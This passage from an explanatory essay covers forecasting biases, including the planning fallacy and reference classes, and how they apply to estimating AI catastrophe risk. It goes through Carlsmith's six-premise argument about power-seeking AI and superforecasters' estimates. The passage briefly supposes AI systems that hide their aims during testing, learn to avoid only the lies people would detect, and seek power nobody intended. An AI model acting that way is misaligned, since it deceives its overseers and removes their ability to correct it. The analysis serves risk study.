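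This is a different mistake from the one Bar-Hillel found, where people *underestimate* the chance that at least one of several things will happen. A gambler who can see that a bag is 10% red knows the chance for a single draw and goes wrong in combining the draws. In the power cut example, the person has to estimate each part, and those estimates are too high compared with the whole. A list of ten routes to an AI catastrophe could lead to either mistake. A reader who accepts a 5% chance for each route and then guesses the total may guess too low, while a reader who estimates each route and adds up the answers may get a total that is too high.

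### Is it an error of reasoning or of wording?

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many people who fail the Linda problem take "probable" to mean plausible or credible rather than mathematically probable. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's description would be irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Participants may therefore reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants to know which statement is more plausible given the description.

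To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom chose the conjunction over one of its parts. The students then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who chose the conjunction gave no mathematical explanation. The study was small, and the students explained the word after they had answered, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

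Hertwig and Gigerenzer predicted that people would do better if asked how many people fit each statement, because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman had already found an effect of this kind. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure. Only 25% did when the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people made it easier to see that one group is inside the other.

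Wording can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when the question contains neither "probable" nor "and". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colors they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence is the longer one without its opening green, so it comes up whenever the longer one does.

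Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested the wording with 1,032 people online, repeating a 2001 study by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, which differed between groups. The average answer was 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists", a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). A third group, given "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to read as "bank tellers or feminists", averaged 20 (d = 0.50).

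The effect did not appear for a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18 of 100 people like him would be Republicans and 15 would be both Republicans and artists. James may have been a poor test, since they estimated that only 36 of 100 people like him would be artists, while 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists. But the result suggests that an added detail has to fit the character very well before it raises an estimate.

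*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* argues that learning Linda's job changes people's idea of who she is, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply. Rewording the problem to prevent this reduced the share who chose the conjunction from 64% to 39%. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that paying for correct answers had a small positive effect (d = 0.19). In the last of three studies in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people like Linda, but not their errors about games with stated odds.

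Wording explains part of the effect, perhaps a large part in the original Linda problem. It explains the forecasters' answers less well, because they were used to probabilities and answered in percentages. Asking about numbers of people seems to help most when the same person answers both questions and can notice the conflict. When different people saw each version of the Linda problem, the effect remained even with that wording.

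### Stories and lists in writing about AI

Suppose a month-by-month scenario about AI has ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole story about an 11% chance of coming true. A reader who finds each event a natural result of the last may think the story is likely, especially if the author has added plausible details about which company leads and what the president decides. Those details make the story more vivid but reduce its probability further.

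Optimistic scenarios have the same problem. In one, AI spreads slowly through the economy, companies fix each fault as it appears, and regulators catch up before any system becomes dangerous. This scenario also depends on several things all happening, though it may sound less like fiction than a story about machines taking over.

Critics can also wrongly conclude that catastrophe is improbable because one detailed story that ends in it is improbable. If that story has a 1% chance of coming true, the chance of catastrophe is at least 1%, and it could be far higher because other stories may end the same way.

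A list can make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is. Someone who thinks the overall risk is 8% might give 3% to each of six separate routes when asked about them, for a total of 18%. Someone who reads about testing, monitoring, regulation, emergency shutdown and international agreements may lower their estimate of the risk without learning whether any of these works. One way to check is to divide the future into outcomes that can't overlap, describe the good and bad ones in similar detail, and make the probabilities add up to 100%. The list should include a category for routes nobody has thought of. Support theory suggests people will give this category too low a probability, because it brings no examples to mind.

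If the estimates disagree, the longer list may have misled the reader, or it may have reminded them of a real danger or safeguard they had overlooked. Support theory describes how people's estimates change but doesn't show which estimate is right.

### When a detailed scenario is legitimate

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a probability. If someone says an AI system has no way to gain power, one coherent story is a fair reply even if the story is unlikely, provided that each step is possible.

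Writing a scenario can also test whether an author's beliefs are consistent. The author might believe that AI will automate most research by a certain year, that it will need far more computing power to do so, and that the supply of chips will grow slowly. To write a month-by-month account, the author would have to explain where the chips come from, and may find that the three beliefs conflict. A scenario that passes this test still needs a separate estimate of its probability.

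Detail also makes a forecast more informative. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. A dated scenario such as AI 2027 gives readers events they can check, unlike a warning that AI may one day be dangerous.

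## The planning fallacy and the choice of comparison cases

A plan is a detailed scenario in which every step goes as intended. People who forecast from their plans often finish late, even when they know that similar work ran late before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. It matters for AI because much of the debate is about when a dangerous capability will arrive and whether the work to make it safe will be finished by then.

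### What students forecast and what happened

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would hand in their thesis. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

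| Assumption | Average forecast | Students who finished by their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, not counting four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half the students missed their worst-case dates, though a true worst-case date should almost never be missed. The forecasts were still informative, since students who gave later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

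A second study suggests that the students weren't just trying to make a good impression. Participants who were told that the researchers would check their forecasts against the results were just as optimistic as the rest. The tasks were everyday ones, such as writing an essay or cleaning a flat. On average, participants were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, and they finished 37% of them on time.

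In a third study, other students thought aloud while they forecast when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about problems that might come up, and 1% about past problems. When asked, most could remember being late. But the reasons they gave for their own lateness were more temporary and more specific to that one project than those they gave for a friend's. Someone who was late because a printer broke has little reason to expect to be late again. However, the students chose which occasions to explain, so they may have picked ones that really were unusual.

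Reminding people of their past experience was not enough to correct their forecasts. In a fourth study, students recalled that they usually finished short assignments about a day before the deadline, and then made forecasts nearly as optimistic as those of students who hadn't been reminded. The bias disappeared only when students also worked out the date their habit implied and described how they might come to finish on that date. Even then, individual forecasts were wrong by about two days on average, as in the other groups, but more of the errors were pessimistic.

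Outsiders had the opposite bias. In the fourth study, participants took an average of 6.8 days to finish their work. They had predicted 5.5 days, while other students predicted they would take 8.5.

The fallacy doesn't appear everywhere. In laboratory experiments that Simon Handley helped run at the University of Plymouth, people mostly overestimated how long tasks would take. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) distinguishes the time spent working on a task from the date it is finished. People misjudge the date more because it also depends on interruptions, other commitments and procrastination. A laboratory mostly keeps these out, which is one likely reason the fallacy didn't appear in those experiments.

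### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman once helped a team write a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. When the team's curriculum expert was then asked about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

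The first estimates came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it bases them on plans and scenarios and neglects past statistics. Kahneman later wrote in the McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view in the curriculum case was surely a fluke. He claimed only that, with a well-chosen set of comparison cases, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies.

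*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a set of similar past projects (the reference class), works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. In a class of 172 road projects, half went over budget by more than about 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. A planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million should therefore budget £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80% chance.

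Other kinds of project have gone worse. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports average cost overruns of 24% for roads, 40% for railways and 96% for dams, from a database of 2,062 projects. The railways also delivered about a third less benefit than forecast. Averages can hide the worst cases. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that 18% of IT projects overran their budgets by more than 50%, and that those projects overran by an average of 447%.

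Besides optimism, deliberate understatement can cause these overruns. An engineer told one consultant that nothing would be built if engineers gave the true expected costs. Flyvbjerg thinks such understatement matters most in large, politically important projects. Even if everyone is honest, a government that approves the projects that look cheapest will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated. The students had no funding to win, so their results are better evidence that people also deceive themselves.

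A reference class can also go out of date. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, used public data to examine all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4%, and in the later half of the period the typical scheme came in 6% under budget. Chapman attributes this to changes in practice, including better cost estimates. The British government began requiring planners to correct for optimism in the early 2000s, so planners' use of the outside view may have helped make the older overrun figures obsolete. Chapman also objects that nobody can check Flyvbjerg's database independently, which is a fair complaint because so many planners use its figures.

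### Correcting a plan with past overruns

Suppose an AI company plans to have a new monitoring system ready in 12 months. Its last ten safety projects took these multiples of their planned times:

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.5, 4.0

Only two of the ten finished on time, which suggests about a 20% chance of finishing within 12 months. The median multiple is 1.4, so the company has about an even chance of finishing within 17 months. Eight of the ten took at most 1.8 times as long as planned, so for 80% confidence it should allow nearly 22 months.

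The past projects were delayed by things their planners hadn't thought of. The multiples include those delays, so the calculation can allow for unforeseen problems without identifying them. But there are only ten projects, so the estimate of the worst delays depends heavily on one or two projects.

### Splitting a task into parts

Someone without records of past projects can try listing the parts of a task before estimating how long it will take. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they were buying for gave longer estimates. Since people usually finish later than they forecast, a longer estimate is usually a better one. Listing the ways an event could happen similarly raises the probability people give it.

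But the effect depends on which parts people list. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked students how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning only quick parts of the job (adding italics and bold type) made the estimates shorter. In another experiment, about getting ready for a date, people gave longer estimates when the question mentioned an early step than when it mentioned a late one.

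Wiese and colleagues describe the research on splitting tasks as mixed. Splitting seems to help less when a task has few parts or lies in the distant future, and asking for a detailed plan can make people more optimistic. They suggest planning backwards from the finish, which led people to predict later completion dates in four experiments. None of these tasks was much like a research programme, where perhaps nobody knows the parts in advance.

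### Forecasts about AI

An AI company that announces when it will finish a system is, like the students, forecasting its own work. It may also gain from naming an early date if that attracts investors. Independent forecasters are more like the outsiders in the last student experiment, who tended to predict dates that were too late. The planning fallacy is therefore a reason to expect companies to miss their own dates, but little reason to think that AI forecasts in general are too early.

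Past forecasts of AI progress include large errors in both directions. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast scores on AI benchmarks. At the time, the best system solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and earlier results suggested that larger models would improve only slowly. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a system reached 50% in mid-2022. Progress was also faster than expected on a second benchmark, though somewhat slower on a test of how well systems resist deliberately misleading images. Superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, also underestimated AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion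 Tournament of 2022.

These misses are evidence against assuming that slow change will continue, but not against every use of past cases. Someone who compared MATH with other language benchmarks on which scores had risen quickly, instead of extrapolating from the first few MATH results, might have forecast faster progress.

Plans to make AI safe are also prone to the planning fallacy. In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. An argument for low risk that assumes safety research will finish on schedule needs the same correction as an argument for high risk that assumes a company will meet its launch date.

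Whether safety work is ready in time depends on how much both it and the model release slip. Suppose the company in the example plans to release a new model in 18 months and wants its monitoring system ready by then. Six of the ten past projects took at most 1.5 times as long as planned, so if the release date is fixed, the chance that monitoring is ready in time is about 60%. If the release can also slip, with delays that follow the same distribution but are independent of monitoring's, the chance rises to 78%. If both projects always slip by the same factor, monitoring will certainly be ready first. The claim that competition may keep a release on schedule while safety work falls behind is about incentives and needs its own evidence.

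### Which past cases count

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases has to decide what AI resembles. People who expect little harm often point to technology scares, such as the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, most of which came to nothing. This sample favors false alarms, because people remember those as scares and call the warnings that proved right something else. It is also unclear how to count a danger that people averted because they took the warning seriously, as they did when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nor can the list include a catastrophe that killed everyone, since no one would have survived to record it.

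Others compare advanced AI with the arrival of a new and more capable species. Many large animals died out after humans reached their continents, mostly without anyone intending it. This comparison focuses on what happens to the less capable party, but people design and test AI systems, whereas those animals had no such control over humans. The class is also hard to define. If it includes every species that spread to a new place, most did little damage. If it includes only species far more intelligent than their rivals, humans may be the only example, which is too few to estimate how often such species harm others.

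A third comparison is with the farming and industrial revolutions. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of that size would make the economy double within weeks or months. The comparison supports very fast change but not extinction, since humanity survived both revolutions. But many societies did not survive contact with industrial powers, so the lesson depends on whether people using AI are more like those powers or the societies they conquered.

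People in the AI debate call the exchange of such comparisons "reference class tennis". Averaging the classes doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result can depend heavily on the weight given to one class. Suppose a reader gives technology scares a weight of 60% and a catastrophe rate of 0.1%, industrial revolutions a weight of 30% and a rate of 1%, and new species a weight of 10% and a rate of 30%. The average is about 3.4%, and nine tenths of it comes from new species, the class with the least weight. Moving five points of weight from new species to technology scares lowers the average to 1.9%.

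The claim that AI is unlike anything before doesn't rule out useful comparisons either. Flyvbjerg finds that managers routinely call their projects unique when dozens of similar ones exist. Nobody had landed people on the Moon before the Apollo programme, but other large engineering projects were still a reasonable comparison for its cost. NASA's leaders thought their engineers' estimate of $10 billion assumed that everything would work. The engineers raised it to $13 billion, the leaders asked Congress for $20 billion, and the programme stayed within that budget. Those comparisons would have been little help in predicting an outcome with no precedent, and Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss such outcomes.

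### When each view has earned trust

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out a version of reference class forecasting that uses both views. The forecaster makes an ordinary estimate, judges how predictable such cases are, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

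where r is 0 if such estimates have had no relation to the results and 1 if they have tracked them perfectly. If similar projects took 20 months on average, a team's own estimate is 12 months, and r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is about 15 months.

For roads, planners can calculate both the average and r from completed projects, so the outside view deserves a lot of weight. The inside view is more trustworthy when people have done nearly the same task before. In one of the Plymouth experiments, people who had already done a substantial part of a task predicted more accurately how long it would take. The inside view also deserves more weight when something has changed that the past cases don't reflect, if the forecaster can show that the change matters. For forecasts of AI benchmark scores a year ahead, both views deserve some weight, because forecasters now have many past results for comparison,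 but new methods can break the trend.

For an AI catastrophe, there is no agreed reference class to average and no set of past forecasts from which to estimate r. An outside view is therefore also an informal argument, and its main premise is that AI resembles the chosen cases in the ways that matter. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes choosing the right class as "both art and science" even for railways and bridges.

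## Writing an argument out as premises, maps and probabilities

A premise about what AI resembles is easy to accept without noticing. The most direct remedy is to write down every premise, check whether the conclusion follows from them, and assign each one a probability.

### The method step by step

One argument for low risk is that AI won't cause a catastrophe because it will improve gradually. Weak systems would then misbehave before strong ones do, and people would notice and fix the problem. This is a cruder version of a point Ben Garfinkel made in his 2020 interview. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives several replies to the argument.

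The first step is to state the conclusion precisely enough that people would agree on whether it had come true. "AI won't cause a catastrophe" could mean any large disaster or only extinction, and could cover this decade or all time. "By 2070, AI systems will not have permanently taken power from humanity" is more precise, although it leaves out catastrophes that people cause by using AI.

The next step is to list the premises, including the hidden ones:

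1. AI will improve gradually.
2. If it does, weak systems will show dangerous tendencies while people can still correct them.
3. People will notice these tendencies.
4. They will find a way to remove them.
5. Everyone who builds powerful systems will use that remedy, or wait until they can.

Carlsmith doubts the fifth premise, which was hidden, because some developers may go ahead with a system they know is dangerous, for profit or to keep up with a rival. He compares this to climate change, which is still unsolved although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

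Then the author has to define each term. "Gradually" could mean "in line with past trends" or "slowly". Carlsmith points out that progress can be very fast without breaking from past trends. The first premise is easier to believe if "gradually" means "in line with past trends", but the second premise depends on it meaning "slowly", because people need time to react. "Remove" is ambiguous too. A developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect.

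A reader can test whether the conclusion follows by looking for a counterexample. Suppose people remove every dangerous tendency they see in weak systems, but strong systems develop one that weak systems never had. The premises would be true, and people would still lose power. To repair the argument, the author must claim that weak systems will show *every* dangerous tendency, which is much harder to believe.

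The last step is to give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Suppose a reader gives the repaired premises 80%, 50%, 90%, 70% and 75%, which multiply to about 19%. If the reader thinks humanity is 80% likely to keep power even when a premise fails, the total probability that humanity keeps power is about 84%. The reader can see that the argument is weak, especially at the second premise, even though they still consider its conclusion likely.

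### Argument maps

An argument map shows the premises as a tree, with the conclusion at the top. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes software that groups premises under one green bracket if they support the conclusion only in combination, and puts reasons that would each support it alone under separate green brackets. Objections go under red brackets, and hidden premises have a dashed border. Whoever draws the map must decide whether two claims support the conclusion only together or each on its own, which makes a large difference to how doubts about the claims affect confidence in the conclusion.

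Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from real philosophy texts. The comparison group was 56 other first-years, recruited mainly from students who had wanted a place in the seminar. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions from an average of 15.9, while the others improved by 0.5 from 17.4 (d = 0.71). In a separate comparison, a grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored 15 essays by seminar students and 44 from a lecture course. Of the seminar students' essays, 81% scored above the average for the lecture course (d = 0.87).

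These are large improvements, but the diagrams may not have caused them. The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. Seminar students also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got detailed feedback, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching. Some other recent studies using the LSAT found only slight improvements. The researchers also didn't count how many hidden errors students could find in a long argument, so the study is stronger evidence that mapping helps people understand arguments than that it helps them catch mistakes.

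### Branches that nobody drew

A map can also falsely reassure people by drawing their attention to what is on it. The best evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978, in which people saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

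People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The instructions warned them that the diagram probably didn't cover every possibility. Adding the failures from the missing branches should have raised "other" to 46.8%, but this group gave it only 14.0%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and gave "other" 22.7% when it should have had 61.1%.

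Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did little better. When three branches were missing, they assigned 21.5% to "other", but the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still didn't allow fully for the missing branches.

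Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error: people might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the diagram because it looks authoritative. The main explanation was that the missing causes didn't come to mind. Unclear categories made the error worse, but trust in the diagram had no effect. A warning that the list is incomplete may therefore do little good. It is probably better to have someone who hasn't seen the map make their own list, and then compare the two.

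A map can also leave out connections between branches. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. The cables that controlled them ran close together, and one fire damaged all five. Someone who argues that AI is safe because five safeguards would all have to fail should check whether they share a similar weakness.

### Does splitting an estimate make it more accurate?

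The last step of the method splits one hard estimate into several that are supposed to be easier. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reported an experiment with 151 people, which suggested that splitting improves judgements. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that whether splitting helps depends on the quantity. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The table shows the factor by which estimates were typically wrong for five of the ten quantities, where 1 would be exactly right.

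| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting a quantity into parts helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but hurt with three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend it only when people are very unsure of a quantity, the quantity is extreme, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The immigration problem did not meet the last condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

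Splitting also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. With splitting, they expected 33% and achieved 9%.

Multiplication is especially risky when the errors are in the same direction. Two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. If the probabilities for six premises are each 20% too low, the product is only about a quarter of the correct value. This could easily happen with AI risk, because a reader who has too much faith in human institutions will probably underestimate the probability of several premises for the same reason. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide to the method, contains the same warning about multiplied estimates.

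None of these experiments concerned the probability of a future event. People are very unsure about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but an estimate of 5% or 30% isn't an extreme number like four billion bushels. It is also unclear whether the parts are easier to judge. "Will AI systems that have already done great damage go on to take power permanently?" seems about as hard as the original question. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that splitting the question will make the final number more accurate. Splitting is easier to defend as a way to find out where people disagree.

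### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to apply the whole method to AI risk. It covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and only those before 2070. In plain words, the premises and his original probabilities are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. (65%)
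2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use. (40%)
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total. (65%)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
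6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The conclusion combines the six premises, so it follows automatically. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the conclusion a probability of about 5%.

The first figure comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't discuss. He isn't certain of the second because collections of specialised programs might do the work without any one system that makes plans. He gives the third only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. Training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests should reveal many problems. But a system might hide its aims, and competition might lead companies to accept the risk.

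On the fourth premise, he expects warning signs, and everyone involved has reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects the least responsible developers to put pressure on the rest. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the loss of all human power. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

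Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people tend to underestimate the probability of whatever a list leaves out, so this addition is especially open to the suspicion that it is too small.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He also wrote versions in which each premise describes things going well, and they gave about a 95% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. He found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Asking people who hadn't seen the six-premise version to estimate the short one would be a better test.

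In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The updated report keeps the original figures for the premises, so readers can't see which ones he changed his mind about. Raising the third premise from 40% to 78% would be enough to produce the new estimate, but so would smaller increases to several premises.

### What the reviewers' numbers show

Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith worked for, asked outside readers to comment on a draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve of the reviews collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* are public. The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

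Two reviewers arrived at a total of about 2% for different reasons. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise 10% and the fourth 95%, while an anonymous software engineer gave them 90% and 10%. Wallace thinks it unlikely that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but expects great damage if people use ones that seek power. The engineer expects the systems to arrive and people to prevent the damage. Their totals alone would not have revealed this disagreement. News of faster AI progress should worry Wallace much more than the engineer.

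The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They answered separately, then discussed the questions as a team with some other superforecasters, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The last column of the table shows what Carlsmith's original 5.1% would become if he used the superforecasters' median for the premise in that row and kept his own figures for the rest.

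| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith's product with this median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

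The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with his 21%. Including the fourth premise brings the figures closer, to about 10% and 14%. They mainly disagree about the fifth premise, which concerns what happens after AI systems have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Their estimates for it differ by a factor of eight. Evidence about how well societies recover control after large failures would do more to settle this dispute than evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. If both sides gave the first premise a probability of 100% and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's product would be 7.9% and the superforecasters' 0.26%.

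### Why 0.2% and 1% can both come from the same group

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%. A gap like this can appear even if every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products.

Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises. One gives the premises 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% to both. Multiplying each person's two probabilities gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median is 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. That is a poor summary of what the group believes, even though nobody made a mistake.

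Some of the forecasters may also have been inconsistent. They may have found it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises were true, or have been reluctant to give a direct estimate of the overall probability far below 1%. Critics of the method say that multiplying many stages biases the result downwards, and the survey asked each superforecaster whether their own product differed from their direct estimate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing each forecaster's product with their own direct estimate, rather than comparing the group's two numbers. Even then, an inconsistency would show that at least one of that forecaster's numbers should change, but not which one.

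### Why Carlsmith hardly moved

In the 2023 post *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith writes that the results changed his view somewhat. He gives three main reasons for not changing it more. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

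Carlsmith adds that he is less inclined to defer on the sixth premise because it is largely a question of ethics. That is fair, but the sixth premise accounts for only a factor of 2.4 of the disagreement. The fifth matters much more, and it is a forecast about events. He also concedes that good forecasters may do better because of how they weigh considerations, which their written arguments might not show. That weakens his first reason, since the forecasters' numbers could be informative even if he finds their arguments unconvincing.

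Carlsmith accepts that the superforecasters' lower numbers should change his view at least a little, since they should make him less confident in it if higher numbers would have made him more confident. The size of the update depends on how surprising the result was. He did not forecast it beforehand, but he thinks he would have considered lower numbers more likely than similar or higher ones, which makes the update smaller.

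So the exercise located the disagreement but did little to reduce it. It was still worth doing, because readers now know to look first at the arguments for and against the fifth premise.

### Extracting the premises by machine

Writing out an argument takes a long time, and few people do it. A prototype called AMTAIR uses language models to automate part of this work for texts about AI risk. It extracts the claims and the links between them, then the probabilities. A person can correct the structure before the tool adds the probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that point to it. Users can change one probability and see how the conclusion changes.

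The system's developer expects it to miss connections that a text leaves implicit. For example, an author might write that current methods could make AI safe, but that economic pressure makes technical solutions look insufficient. A human reader would see that the second point undercuts the first, but the program may record two unrelated claims. The developer argues that such failures are often useful because they show where the text is ambiguous. That is plausible, but a user would still need to check whether the author or the program was at fault.

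Hidden premises are a harder problem because they aren't in the text. If the program leaves one out, readers of the diagram may overlook it, as people did with the shortened fault trees. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback loops, which AI development probably contains. For example, an accident may lead to regulation, which changes how companies build the next system. The developer proposes tests with contradictory, circular and deliberately misleading texts, but lists them as future work. Until there are results from such tests, AMTAIR's output is best treated as a first draft for someone to correct.

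### Do the numbers lend false precision?

A common objection is that exact probabilities for an unprecedented event make guesswork look like measurement. Carlsmith's own numbers give this objection some support. When he used low and high values for his premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

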